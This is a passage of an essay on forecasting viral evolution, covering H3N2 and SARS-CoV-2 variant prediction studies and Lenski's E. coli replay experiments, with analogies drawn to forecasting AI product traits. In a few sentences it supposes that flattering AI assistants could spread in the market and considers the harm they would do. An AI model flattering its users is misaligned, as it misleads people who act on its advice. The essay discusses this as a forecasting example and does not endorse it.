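Koelle and Rasmussen (2015), in *The effects of a deleterious mutation load on patterns of influenza*, report that Łuksza and Lässig's model predicted which clades would grow with 93% accuracy and which would decline with 76% accuracy. Both numbers are needed to judge the method, because a forecaster who always predicted growth would get every growing clade right and every declining one wrong. Random guessing would produce two scores that add up to about 100%, while Łuksza and Lässig's add up to 169%. Predicting only the direction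 of change is a lenient test, though, because a clade that rises from 20% to 22% counts as much as one that takes over.

Neher, Russell and Shraiman (2014), in *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees*, ignored what the mutations do and used only the virus's family tree, which they reconstructed from sequences. A fit virus leaves many descendants, so its part of the tree should branch rapidly. Their local branching index adds up the length of all the branches around a point in the tree and gives less weight to those farther away:

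λᵢ(τ) = ∫ e^(−d/τ) dℓ,

where the integral runs over the whole tree, d is the distance from point i, and τ sets how quickly the weight falls. Suppose one virus has five separate lines of descent, each of length τ, and another has a single unbranched line of length 5τ. The total length is the same, but the descendants add 3.16τ to the first virus's index and only 0.99τ to the second's.

For each year from 1995 to 2013, Neher and colleagues took sequences from May to February, picked the one with the highest index and measured its genetic distance to the viruses of the following winter. The index gave an informative forecast in 16 of the 19 years and a nearly optimal one in about 30% of them. On average it did about as well as Łuksza and Lässig's model. It also did substantially better than fitting an exponential curve to each clade's recent growth and choosing the fastest-growing clade.

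The index failed in 1995, 1996 and 2002. In several of its weaker years, including 1995 and 2002, mutations of large effect abruptly changed how antibodies recognised the virus. Such a mutation does not show up in a tree until it has begun to spread. Neher and colleagues tried giving extra weight to mutations at the sites responsible for earlier changes of this kind, but the false alarms cancelled out the gains.

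False alarms occur partly because a mutation's fate depends on the virus that carries it. In Koelle and Rasmussen's simulations, a large escape mutation could take over if it arose in a virus with few harmful mutations, but in an average virus it spread for a while and then died out. *Prediction, dynamics, and visualization of antigenic phenotypes of seasonal influenza viruses* (Neher, Bedford and colleagues, 2015) describes a real case, the mutation K158R, which weakens antibody recognition about fourfold and has arisen repeatedly without ever becoming common.

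### Seasons the models had not seen

Huddleston and colleagues scored all the competing predictors by the smallest average number of amino acid differences between the population each forecast predicted and the one observed a year later, so lower scores are better. Their naive model predicted that next year's viruses would be identical to this year's. They developed the models on data from October 1990 to October 2015, with 23 forecast dates for validation, then fixed the settings and tested the models on eight dates from the next four years.

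The predictors included epitope mutations, mutations outside the epitopes, the branching index, and each clade's change in share over the previous six months. Another predictor came from laboratory tests of how well antibodies against earlier strains recognise a new one.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error, 1990–2015 | Average error, 2015–2019 | Held-out dates on which it beat "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|
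| Non-epitope mutations and branching index | 5.44 | 7.70 | 4 of 8 |
| Branching index | 5.68 | 8.40 | 2 of 8 |
| Antibody tests and non-epitope mutations | 5.82 | 5.97 | 6 of 8 |
| Recent change in share | 6.13 | 6.90 | 5 of 8 |
| No change (naive model) | 6.40 | 6.82 | – |
| Epitope mutations | 7.13 | 6.70 | 5 of 8 |
| Best achievable with existing strains | 2.60 | 2.28 | – |

The model that performed best on the earlier data did worse on the later data than a naive model that assumes no change. Only the models that included antibody tests beat the naive model by a statistically significant margin in the held-out seasons. The best of them combined those tests with non-epitope mutations and reduced the error by 0.85 amino acids, about a fifth of the reduction possible with a perfect forecast. Recent growth, the predictor most like a market trend, did slightly worse on average than the naive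 model.

Much of the branching index's poor score came from one clade, A2/re. In the year to April 2018 it grew from less than 15% of H3N2 viruses worldwide to more than 50%, although it had no new way of escaping antibodies. The index predicted further success because the clade had been branching quickly, but by October 2018 it had fallen to about 30%, and a year later it was extinct. There were only eight forecast dates, and one-year forecasts made every six months overlap, so a single unusual clade can decide the ranking. Huddleston and colleagues also could not rule out that the index-based model was overfitted, meaning that its settings matched peculiarities of the earlier years.

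Huddleston and colleagues found clear signs of overfitting in the epitope model. Its list of 49 epitope sites came from a survey of mutations that had succeeded between 1968 and 2005. The model beat "no change" on the first three validation dates, but stopped doing so with the forecast for April 2006. To test how much hindsight could help, they made a new list of sites where mutations had spread through the global virus population between 1990 and 2015. With that list, the error over the same years fell to 5.71, but in the held-out seasons it rose to 8.06, well above the naive model's. They concluded that earlier epitope models had succeeded partly by "borrowing from the future". A retrospective test can therefore be misleading even when every sequence in it predates the forecast, because the researcher may have chosen the predictors knowing the outcome.

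Predicting whether each clade would grow or decline was also harder than finding one strain that resembled the future population. In the held-out seasons, the best model correctly predicted 52% of the clades that grew and 58% of those that declined, little better than guessing. But the strain it picked as closest to the future population was always among the best 20% of those available, and half the time among the best 1%. The naive model, which picks the strain nearest the centre of the current population, also did well. In all 12 seasons with a new vaccine strain and enough data, its pick was genetically closer to the next year's viruses than the WHO's choice.

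That comparison is somewhat unfair to the WHO. A vaccine strain has to provoke useful immunity and grow well in production, and genetic distance measures neither. *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy* (Huddleston and Bedford, 2025) reports that sequences become public about three months after collection on average, so the WHO's experts may also have older data than a retrospective test uses. Still, the result shows that a method that forecasts no change can achieve much of the apparent skill in this field.

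### What rising mutations do next

In *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (2021), Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues tested the assumption behind most of these methods, that a growing variant will keep growing. They tracked the monthly share of every new mutation in the two surface proteins of H3N2 from 2000 onwards, using about 45,000 hemagglutinin and 36,000 neuraminidase sequences. They then examined what happened to mutations that had risen from zero to a share of about 30%.

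There were 120 such cases. If most of these mutations had a lasting advantage, their average share should have kept rising. Instead, it stayed near 30%, its level when the researchers identified the rise. Some mutations later took over and others vanished, but within about two months, a mutation's earlier rise no longer indicated which way it would go.

The same held for the final outcome. A mutation's chance of fixation roughly equaled its current share, as expected for a neutral variant, so a mutation with a 30% share had roughly a 30% chance. Current frequency was therefore the best available predictor of fixation, and most of the other information forecasters had used added little. Mutations with a high branching index fixed no more often than those with a low one. Of four published lists of epitope sites, only the shortest, with seven positions, identified mutations that did better than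 chance. Researchers had compiled such lists partly from sites that had changed in the past.

A few features did help predict which mutations would fix. Mutations that had arisen more than once in the tree fixed somewhat more often than their frequency implied, as did mutations at positions where three or more variants had competed. A low number of probably harmful mutations also predicted fixation, as did, to a small extent, presence in many regions of the world. Unlike in H3N2, rising mutations in H1N1pdm, the H1N1 virus that has circulated since the 2009 pandemic, kept rising on average and fixed moderately more often than their current frequency would suggest.

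Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues checked the effect of small samples and found that it did not change the pattern. The check matters because noisy data could cause some of the flattening. A few early months had only about ten sequences, which gives a 30% share a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so anyone who selects rising mutations will include some whose share only looked high by chance. A flat average also does not prove that every mutation was neutral, since lasting winners and losers could cancel out, but it does mean that a forecaster needs something other than the rise itself to tell them apart.

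Competition between several beneficial mutations seems too weak to explain this. In the researchers' simulations of a fairly stable environment, nearly every mutation that passed a few percent of the population went on to take over. To bring the odds of taking over down towards those of a neutral mutation, they had to change which mutations were beneficial about 40 times in the period one mutation would need to spread through the population. Even then, the simulated viruses looked more like H1N1pdm than H3N2.

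Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues compared the branching index with the consensus sequence, which takes the most common amino acid at each position in the current population. Over 16 years of data, the consensus was as close to future viruses as the strain with the highest index, or slightly closer. The top-ranked strain matched the consensus exactly in 19 of 48 four-month periods, because the index tends to be highest near the base of the largest clade. Viruses there have fewer recent mutations, and most recent mutations disappear, so these viruses resemble future ones better than a random strain does. The 2014 test of the index used a random strain as its main baseline, and a method can score well against that baseline without identifying which viruses are fitter.

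### Advantages that fade as a variant spreads

Hemagglutinin evolves under strong selection, yet its common mutations drift as if they were neutral. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of adapting pathogens and host immunity* (Barrat-Charlaix and Neher, 2024) offers a way to reconcile the two findings. A new variant grows because many people lack immunity to it, but its advantage shrinks as it infects them and they become immune. People's immune histories also differ, so a mutation that evades one person's antibodies may make no difference to another's. In the model, these differences slow the variant's growth, which gives immunity time to build up, and the variant stalls at an intermediate share.

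A simplified version needs only two equations. Let x be the variant's share, s its current growth advantage and ν the rate at which spread erodes that advantage:

dx/dt = s x(1 − x),  ds/dt = −ν x s.

The first is the logistic growth behind the logit equation, except that s is no longer constant. Dividing the second by the first gives ds/dx = −ν/(1 − x). A variant that starts very rare with an advantage s₀ therefore has an advantage of s₀ + ν ln(1 − x) by the time its share is x. Setting this to zero gives the share at which it stops growing,

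β = 1 − e^(−s₀/ν).

The variant stalls at 63% if ν equals s₀, at 28% if ν is three times s₀, and at 95% if ν is a third of s₀. The hypothetical variant that started at 10% with an advantage of 0.20 a month would reach 93% after two years if the advantage lasted. If ν were also 0.20, it would never exceed about 67%.

What happens next depends on later variants. Suppose a mutation has stalled at a share x and a new variant appears that will itself spread to a share β. The chance that the newcomer arises in a virus with the older mutation is x. In that case it carries the older mutation along, whose share rises by β(1 − x). Otherwise the share falls by βx. The expected change is

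x · β(1 − x) − (1 − x) · βx = 0.

With x = 0.3 and β = 0.5, for example, the mutation has a 30% chance of jumping to 65% and a 70% chance of dropping to 15%, so its expected share stays at 30%. Its chance of eventual fixation therefore equals its current share, as in the influenza data, even though every variant in the model first rose because of a real advantage.

In the model, a variant can also take over completely. This is more likely when the variant escapes the immunity of most people, when infection with it also protects well against the older strains, or when it transmits better for reasons unrelated to immunity. Barrat-Charlaix and Neher repeated the earlier analysis with H3N2 data up to 2023 and found the same lack of momentum. In SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, mutations that started to rise between 2020 and 2023 usually kept rising steadily, although newer variants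 later replaced many of them.

Fading advantages fit the H3N2 record well, but the 2024 paper mainly shows that they could produce it. Other processes, such as rival variants catching up through their own mutations, may contribute. *Prevalence and the rate of antigenic evolution are jointly determined* (2026) also treats infection and viral evolution as a single process, in which the number of people infected affects how fast the virus escapes immunity. Łuksza, Lässig and their collaborators now track changes in population immunity as well as in the virus in their forecasts.

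*Sequence-structured fitness landscapes predict influenza evolution* (Rodríguez-Horta and Barton, 2026) estimated the fitness effects of individual mutations by pooling information from genetically related viruses. Simulations based on those estimates predicted which circulating mutations would fix or disappear, and what future populations would look like, better than a neutral model and better than multinomial-logistic growth, which extends the logit equation to many variants. If this result holds up, fixation in H3N2 is more predictable than the 2021 analysis suggested. But the paper appeared in late October 2026, so no full season has passed since then, and the history of the epitope sites is a reason to wait for one.

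### From viruses to AI products

Strong selection doesn't always make the winners predictable. Neher, Bedford and colleagues estimated that H3N2 moved away from existing immunity by an average of about 0.7 units a year over three decades, where each unit is a halving of antibody recognition. Someone in 1990 could have correctly predicted that the virus would keep escaping immunity, but would have had great difficulty naming the mutations responsible. Even with good evidence that customers want persistent agents, forecasts of which one will lead the market call for the same caution.

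The statistical part of this lesson applies to any forecaster. A product or behaviour usually attracts attention because it has been growing, so a fair test has to collect everything that grew to the same share, including what later failed, and measure how those cases changed afterwards on average. The forecast should then be compared with a prediction of no change, on data that wasn't used to choose the predictors. Recent growth failed that test in H3N2 but did help prediction in SARS-CoV-2, at least over short periods, so whether it helps predict the growth of AI products has to be tested on AI products.

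Immunity applies to AI assistants only as an analogy. In influenza, immunity erodes the advantage of the mutation itself. An assistant may lose its advantage because rivals copy it, but copying makes the trait more common. A closer parallel to immunity would be users tiring of flattery as it spreads among assistants, though the influenza data cannot show whether they will.

AI forecasters also have far less history to learn from. Virologists now sequence about 40,000 human influenza viruses a year, yet Huddleston and colleagues overfitted models even with 25 years of data. ChatGPT has been on the market for four years, which allows at most four non-overlapping one-year forecasts.

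## How far ahead viral forecasts hold

The vaccine schedule sets the horizon for influenza forecasts. AI forecasters can choose a shorter one, which would also give them more separate forecasts to score. Studies of H3N2 and SARS-CoV-2 give some idea of how much a shorter horizon improves accuracy and why good forecasts eventually fail.

### Shorter horizons and fresher data

Huddleston and Bedford forecast H3N2 populations 12, 9, 6 and 3 months ahead, using sequences collected between 2005 and 2019. Their model combined non-epitope mutations with the branching index. This combination had done best on older seasons but was less accurate on later ones than a forecast of no change. They ran every forecast under three assumptions about the delay between collecting a virus and publishing its sequence: no delay, an average of one month (which laboratories achieved for SARS-CoV-2 in 2021) and an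 average of three months (normal for influenza before the pandemic).

| Horizon | Distance from the real population, no delay (amino acids) | One-month delay | Three-month delay | Average error in a large clade's share, no delay (percentage points) | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.91 | 3.32 | 3.85 | 7 | 10 |
| 6 months | 4.44 | 4.74 | 5.03 | 12 | 15 |
| 9 months | 5.48 | 5.84 | 6.04 | 16 | 19 |
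| 12 months | 6.45 | 6.77 | 6.78 | 20 | 20 |

A large clade here is one with at least 10% of the population at the time of the forecast. With a three-month delay, halving the horizon from 12 months to 6 reduced the average error in such a clade's predicted share by a quarter, from 20 percentage points to 15. (The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this as a fall to 25% of the earlier error.) Individual forecasts for large clades at 12 months could be 78 points too high or too low. At every horizon, the model tended to underestimate small clades that later became common.

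Forecasts improve at short horizons partly because the virus has less time to change, and this may account for most of the gain. When the horizon shrank from 12 months to 3, the model improved by 3.5 amino acids. At the usual rate of change in H3N2 hemagglutinin, a forecast of no change would also have improved by roughly 2.7.

Faster data made almost no difference to the 12-month forecasts. Cutting the delay from three months to one reduced the average distance from 6.78 to 6.77 amino acids, compared with a drop from 3.85 to 3.32 at a 3-month horizon. Compared with a 12-month forecast on three-month-old data, a 6-month horizon improved the predicted clade shares for 19 of 31 future dates. Faster data alone improved them for only 10, and made them slightly worse on average. Huddleston and Bedford suspect that the branching index is the cause, because it tends to overrate large clades and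 may overrate them further when more of their sequences arrive. When they replaced the model's fitness estimates with the best possible ones, calculated in hindsight, faster data helped, but only about a quarter as much as the shorter horizon.

Delays in the data also make current shares harder to estimate. With a three-month delay, estimates of a large clade's current share were up to 29 percentage points too low or 16 too high. Cutting the delay to one month halved the typical error. Someone forecasting AI traits from last quarter's usage survey has the same problem, because they have to forecast even the current share.

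### A month ahead with SARS-CoV-2

Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, tested forecasts over a much shorter horizon of 30 days. They reconstructed the data available in eight countries on the 1st and 15th of each month of 2022, when several Omicron variants replaced one another. The simplest of their four models, multinomial logistic regression, gives each variant a constant growth advantage. The others added refinements such as case counts or advantages that change over time. The naive baseline was that each variant's average share over the latest seven days with data would persist.

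The table gives the mean absolute error, in percentage points, of the regression and the naive baseline for the day of the analysis and for 30 days later.

| Country | Regression, same day | Naive, same day | Regression, 30 days ahead | Naive, 30 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.2 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 13.9 |
| Australia | 2.8 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 15.9 |
| United States | 2.3 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 13.1 |
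| South Africa | 4.3 | 13.2 | 7.0 | 21.4 |
| Japan | 2.1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 17.5 |
| Brazil | 5.9 | 18.3 | 8.4 | 26.8 |
| Vietnam | 8.6 | 25.6 | 11.6 | 33.2 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 7.3 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 38.6 |

The regression's error at 30 days was less than half the naive baseline's in every country, and the more complicated models did about as well as the regression. It beat a forecast of no change much more clearly than any H3N2 model did a year ahead. This is partly because of the year chosen, since a forecast of no change does badly when one variant after another takes over, and partly because of stale data. In Vietnam the naive baseline was already off by 25.6 points on the day of the analysis, so much of the regression's advantage there came from estimating what had happened since the last sequences arrived.

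Typical errors were far smaller than these averages. For the United States, the median error at 30 days was 0.7 points and the mean was 6.3, because most forecasts were nearly exact and a few were badly wrong. A low median error is easy to achieve when one variant already causes almost all infections. The difficult forecasts tended to involve new variants, whose estimated growth advantages changed sharply in their first one to three weeks.

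The models' 95% prediction intervals were also too narrow. In the countries with the most sequences, they contained the true share less than half the time. Abousamra and colleagues suggest two causes: sequence counts vary more than the models allow for, and a variant's advantage changes as it evolves. Collecting more data fixes neither problem. The average error was only slightly higher for South Africa, which had about 170 sequences in a typical 30-day window, than for the United States, which collected about two million over the year. When the researchers randomly discarded sequences from the United Kingdom and Denmark, they found that accuracy stopped improving at about 1,000 sequences a week, and 200 a week gave most of the benefit. With equal sampling, the two countries had similar errors, although Denmark has about a tenth of the population. Random drift in variant shares was therefore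 probably too weak to affect accuracy much, even in Denmark.

The contrast with H3N2 is smaller than it looks, because rising H3N2 mutations lost their momentum within about two months, and a 30-day forecast covers only about half that time.

### Ranking variants that already exist

Measuring a lineage's growth advantage from its share of sequences takes several weeks of data. Obermeyer, Jankowiak and colleagues shortened the wait in *Analysis of 6.4 million SARS-CoV-2 genomes identifies mutations associated with fitness* (2022) by estimating the effects of mutations as well as lineages. Their model treats the logarithm of a lineage's fitness as the sum of contributions from its mutations, estimated from 1,544 named lineages in 1,560 regions. Because the same mutations arose independently in many lineages, the model can use data from older lineages to estimate the fitness of a new one with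 few sequences. Most of the top-ranked mutations raised fitness by about 4% per 5.5 days, the virus's estimated generation time. Twenty such mutations together would roughly double fitness, since 1.04²⁰ is about 2.2.

Given only the data available in mid-December 2021, the model identified the high fitness of BA.2, a branch of Omicron, from 76 sequences. By January 2022 it ranked BA.2 as the fittest lineage so far, and BA.2 later spread around the world. The model would also have forecast the dominance of the Alpha variant in late November 2020, a few weeks before the first published models did. These results are retrospective, so they show only what someone running the model at the time could have known.

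The forecasts of lineage shares were reliable for one to two months, after which a completely new strain tended to disrupt them. The model could not include a strain before there was data on it, but accuracy usually stabilised within two weeks of the strain's arrival in a region.

Obermeyer and colleagues could estimate a lineage's fitness from its list of mutations, even when they had left that lineage out of the data. These estimates agreed closely with those based on the lineage's actual growth. The method can estimate how well a given combination of previously circulating mutations would spread, but it cannot predict whether or when the combination will arise. It also cannot estimate the effect of a mutation that has never circulated.

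The equivalent for AI would be to estimate the appeal of each feature, such as warmth or the ability to work unattended for long periods, from many products that combine features differently. Forecasters could then score a newly announced product by adding up the estimates for its features. This would require each feature to have roughly the same effect in every product, and many more products than the market has supplied so far.

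### Subclade K, from vaccine choice to dominance

Experts chose the flu vaccine for the winter of 2025–26 before anyone had identified subclade K, the branch of H3N2 that dominated the season. WHO published the choice on 28 February 2025 in *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition* (2025), and the vaccine's H3N2 strains belonged to subclade J.2. *Emergence of influenza A(H3N2) subclade K in northeast Ohio in autumn 2025* (Xu, Hull and colleagues, 2026) reports that virologists identified K in June. K had descended from J.2 through a branch called J.2.4, which was already circulating in 2024.

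K then spread fast. *Extended influenza seasons in Australia and New Zealand in 2025* dates its first detection in Australia to 17 July, but K still made up 502 of the 998 sequenced Australian H3N2 viruses from 2025. Makhoul, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *The 'Super Flu' That Wasn't* that surveillance in Scotland first found K in the week of 18 August and that it was the dominant strain five weeks later.

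By September forecasters could measure K's growth advantage. On 23 September Huddleston, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Seasonal influenza circulation patterns and projections for September 2025 to September 2026*, predicted that K, which they still called J.2.4:158D-160K, would keep expanding over the coming year. Their fitted curves did not show it taking over in Africa or South America, but they attributed this to a shortage of samples from those regions and wrote that K should spread widely. The published forecast therefore relied partly on their judgement about regions where the model lacked data.

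The forecasters were right about the direction. *Influenza vaccine effectiveness from nine studies during drifted A(H3N2) subclade K predominance* (Lucaccioni, Marques and colleagues, 2026) reports that subclade K accounted for 94% of the H3N2 viruses that European laboratories had characterised by January. The forecasters' follow-up, *Seasonal influenza circulation patterns and projections for February 2026 to February 2027*, describes K as dominant worldwide.

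The September forecast was not very demanding, since K was already the leading strain in Scotland when it came out. The February decision was much harder. A forecaster could then have predicted a share of the next winter's viruses for J.2.4, K's parent, but could not have picked out K by extrapolating existing shares. Better rankings of the strains then circulating would not have helped either. The September forecast also came too late to change the northern vaccine. Even its own comparison of the available vaccine candidates favoured viruses from J.2.4, and candidates from K itself did not come out closest to the predicted future viruses until February 2026.

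### Forecasting spread and forecasting harm

Many people expected K to be unusually harmful as well as common. *Vaccine-Elicited Antibody Responses to Influenza A(H3N2) Subclade K* (2026) counts 11 hemagglutinin mutations in K that the vaccine strain lacked. Antibodies from ferrets infected with the vaccine strains recognised K poorly. In the September forecasters' model of the ferret data, five of K's mutations together reduced antibody recognition almost ninefold (about 3.1 halvings) relative to J.2.4, not counting the effects of changes already present in J.2.4.

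Human antibodies lost less of their effect against K than ferret antibodies did. *Influenza Activity and Estimated Vaccine Effectiveness During the 2025-2026 Influenza Season* (Azziz-Baumgartner, Budd and colleagues, 2026) reports that antibodies from vaccinated people neutralised K 1.62 times less well than the vaccine virus. The human and ferret tests differ in several ways, so their numbers are not strictly comparable. One plausible reason for the gap is that most adults have been exposed to many strains, while a laboratory ferret has usually been exposed to only one.

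Protection against illness held up too. Lucaccioni and colleagues report that the vaccine was 25% to 45% effective against influenza A across all ages, similar to other seasons. For subclade K, the estimates were 38% and 39% in primary care and 50% in hospitals. The American estimates were 35% against emergency or urgent care visits and 27% against hospital admission. *Modest protection from vaccination against influenza A(H3N2) subclade K, Beijing, China* reports the lowest estimate, 23.5%. None of these figures is high, but low effectiveness is usual for H3N2 vaccines.

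The total harm varied by country. Scottish hospital admissions for influenza peaked at 1,054, compared with 1,600 the winter before, and *Influenza in the UK, annual epidemiological report* estimates 3,798 influenza deaths in England, compared with 9,740 the winter before. In the United States, however, Azziz-Baumgartner and colleagues estimate between 22,000 and 74,000 deaths by mid-March. K made up over 90% of characterised H3N2 viruses in both Europe and the United States, so its share could not have been used to predict how severe the season would be. That share is relative to other strains, whereas harm depends on how many people are infected, their age and immunity, and how ill they become.

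Forecasts about AI traits also need to separate how widely a trait will spread from how much harm it will do. Even if someone correctly predicts that flattering assistants will gain most of the market, the harm will depend on how often people ask them for advice that matters and whether they act on it. A laboratory test of flattery could overstate the harm, as the ferret tests did for K, if users learn to discount praise. It could also understate the harm if the people most easily swayed use assistants most.

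### Rules for forecasting AI traits

Since new strains are what usually end a viral forecast, the useful horizon depends on how often they arrive. If disruptive newcomers appear at random at an average rate λ, the chance of none within a time t is

e^(−λt).

If a newcomer arrives every four months on average, the chance that none arrives is 78% over one month, 37% over four months and 5% over a year. The rate for AI assistants would have to come from past product launches, counting only those that noticeably changed users' behaviour.

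Within that horizon, forecasters should rely on a measured growth advantage rather than an argument about what users ought to like. Measuring it requires recording shares on several dates, preferably in several countries or customer groups. Abousamra and colleagues found that pooling data across countries helped most where data were scarce. Forecasters should give little weight to the first weeks after a launch. They should also make prediction intervals wider than the fitted model suggests, using past forecasts to judge how much wider.

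Products that do not exist yet need odds of their own. Let q be the probability that a disruptive newcomer arrives before the forecast date. The chance that today's leading product will still lead is then

P(lead) = (1 − q) · P(lead | no newcomer) + q · P(lead | newcomer).

If the chance of a newcomer, q, is 40%, and the leader would keep its place 80% of the time without a newcomer and 25% of the time with one, the leader has a 58% chance of keeping its place. Extrapolating from the existing products alone would give 80%.

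The formula also applies to traits, which a newcomer can inherit. In February 2026, several offshoots of K were growing slightly faster than K itself, and the forecasters saw no clear successor among them. Whichever offshoot wins will probably keep most of K's mutations, because it inherited them. If a new coding agent is 90% likely to be as persistent as the one it displaces, and persistence is 95% likely to remain the norm without a newcomer, the overall chance that persistence remains the norm is 93%.

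## Rerunning history in microbes and in song markets

Giving today's leading product a 58% chance of keeping its place implies that history could go more than one way. But a market runs only once, so we can't tell from its record which outcomes would have happened anyway. Biologists face the same problem with the history of life. They partly solve it by starting many populations from the same point and counting how often they reach the same outcome.

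### Gould and Conway Morris

In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked what would happen if the history of life could be rewound like a tape and run again. He thought the result would be utterly different. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again." *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) traces this view to the animals of the Cambrian period, more than 485 million years ago. They had a wide variety of body plans, only a few of which survived, and Gould saw no sign that the survivors were better built than the rest. He compared mass extinctions to lotteries.

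Simon Conway Morris, who had studied some of the same Cambrian fossils, came to the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution* (2010), he argued that evolution is remarkably predictable because separate lineages keep arriving at similar solutions, which biologists call convergence. For example, flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropod dinosaurs, the group that includes the ancestors of birds. Orgogozo cites a count of at least 49 animal lineages that independently evolved light-detecting organs.

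A list of convergences cannot settle whether evolution is repeatable, because it leaves out the lineages that faced the same conditions and evolved differently. Orgogozo notes that biologists tend to pick striking cases and then look for an environmental cause that fits. Many animals in snowy places are white, apparently for camouflage, but the snow flea lives on the snow and is black. Influenza researchers made a similar mistake when they compiled lists of important mutation sites from mutations that had already succeeded.

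Gould was also unclear about which experiment he meant. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) points out that he sometimes described a replay from identical conditions and sometimes one with some early detail changed. The first tests whether chance during the replay changes the outcome, and the second tests whether earlier history does. Microbiologists can run the first by putting identical bacteria in identical flasks, and the second by giving bacteria different histories before moving them all to the same environment.

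### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day his laboratory moves one hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid containing glucose, and the cells multiply until the glucose runs out. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, so the bacteria go through more than 2,000 generations a year. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later.

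Blount and colleagues report that after more than 65,000 generations, all twelve populations were much fitter than their ancestor in this environment and had evolved faster growth and larger cells. Many of the beneficial mutations were in the same genes in several populations, but they rarely changed the same letter of the DNA. Half of the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates. Small differences in fitness also persisted, which suggests that the populations were not all evolving toward exactly the same solution.

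Populations that did about equally well on glucose could differ considerably when researchers tested them on other nutrients. Similarly, competition on one benchmark might bring several companies' AI models to nearly the same score while leaving them quite different in situations the benchmark doesn't cover.

Twelve replicates are enough to identify very repeatable outcomes but not to measure the odds of rare ones. If something happens in all twelve, we can be 95% confident that its probability is at least 78%. If it happens in only one, the 95% confidence interval for its probability runs from 0.2% to 38%.

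The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. In the experiment's best-known result, one population evolved the ability to do so after about 31,000 generations, and its numbers then rose several-fold. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) reports that no other population had evolved this ability by February 2025.

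### Replaying the citrate population

One possible explanation was an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. Another was that citrate use required earlier mutations, which only this population had happened to accumulate. The frozen samples could help distinguish the two, because under the first explanation, bacteria from early and late samples should evolve citrate use equally often.

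Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested this in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (2008). They revived bacteria from 16 points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. Citrate use evolved again only in replays started from generation 20,000 or later, and rarely even then. Something in the population's earlier history had therefore made citrate use more likely, long before anyone could have seen a change in what the bacteria ate.

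In a later paper, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018), Leon, D'Alton and colleagues found that the evolution of citrate use depended on the population keeping its potential to adapt until competition had subsided. According to Blount and colleagues' summary of the findings, citrate use would have been slightly beneficial at the very start, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were far more beneficial, and rare citrate users could not compete with the bacteria that had them. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful. Further mutations, some apparently related to growth on acetate, a waste product of the bacteria, made it slightly beneficial again. By then, large improvements on glucose had become scarce, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

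Under the growth equation, if citrate users had an advantage of 0.01 per generation over the ancestor and a rival had one of 0.10, the ratio of citrate users to the rival would shrink by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,000, in 100 generations. A useful feature in an AI product could disappear for the same reason if it arrives while competitors are making much larger improvements in something else. The same feature might succeed a few years later, when those improvements have slowed.

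In another of Lenski's populations, the lineage that eventually won had at first been measurably less fit than its competitor. In replays from frozen samples, it tended to win again because it was more likely to produce large beneficial mutations later. A forecast based only on early growth rates would have picked the wrong lineage, even if both rates were known exactly.

### The objection to the citrate result

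In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich reported that *E. coli* could evolve citrate use in 12 to 100 generations if it had no other source of carbon. When they kept the glucose but transferred the cultures once a week instead of once a day, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. The mutations were the same kind as those in Lenski's population. They concluded that the rarity of citrate users in Lenski's experiment was "an artifact of the experimental conditions" (quoted on the biology blog Sandwalk, 2016).

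A commentary published with their paper, *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments* (Roth and Maisnier-Patin, 2016), proposes a mechanism. The first step towards citrate use may be an extra copy of the relevant genes, which helps a little once the glucose has gone. But about 1% of cells lose such a copy each generation, and the copies can also slow growth on glucose. At 6.6 generations a day, about 6% of the lineage would lose the extra copy between daily transfers, before counting any slowing of growth. The daily dilution then discards 99% of all cells. With a week between transfers, the citrate users have much longer to multiply.

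Minnich and Hovde add that Lenski started with an unlucky strain. A small deletion disables part of its machinery for taking up succinate, which cells expel as they import citrate. Full use of citrate therefore required a second mutation, which other laboratory strains don't need. They argue that with a different strain, the populations in all twelve flasks would probably have evolved citrate use quickly. They put the combined probability of the two mutations at about 1 in 10¹⁴, or roughly one success among all the cells they count over 33,000 generations.

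Lenski and others reply that experiments with stronger selection do not explain why the trait was so rare under the original conditions. This seems right for those conditions. A fixed chance of 1 in 10¹⁴ could account for one success in twelve populations, but it doesn't explain why the replays succeeded only with bacteria from later generations. Still, Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that the schedule of selection can matter more than the population's history, since changing from daily to weekly transfers made a 15-year wait unnecessary. Their point about the strain also supports a role for history, because the deletion was an accident in the founding clone's ancestry.

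Conway Morris accepted that the citrate result was a case of contingency, but called it "of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and some wild *E. coli* have acquired the ability through plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria can exchange. A prediction that some bacteria would evolve to eat citrate would have been correct, but it would have been nearly impossible to predict which of Lenski's flasks this would happen in, or when.

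### Adaptation, chance and history

Michael Travisano, Judith Mongold and colleagues measured these influences separately in *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995). They took one clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and used each to found three new populations. These 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose, a different sugar.

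The final value of a trait in replicate j from founder i can be written as

z_ij = z₀ + A + H_i + C_ij.

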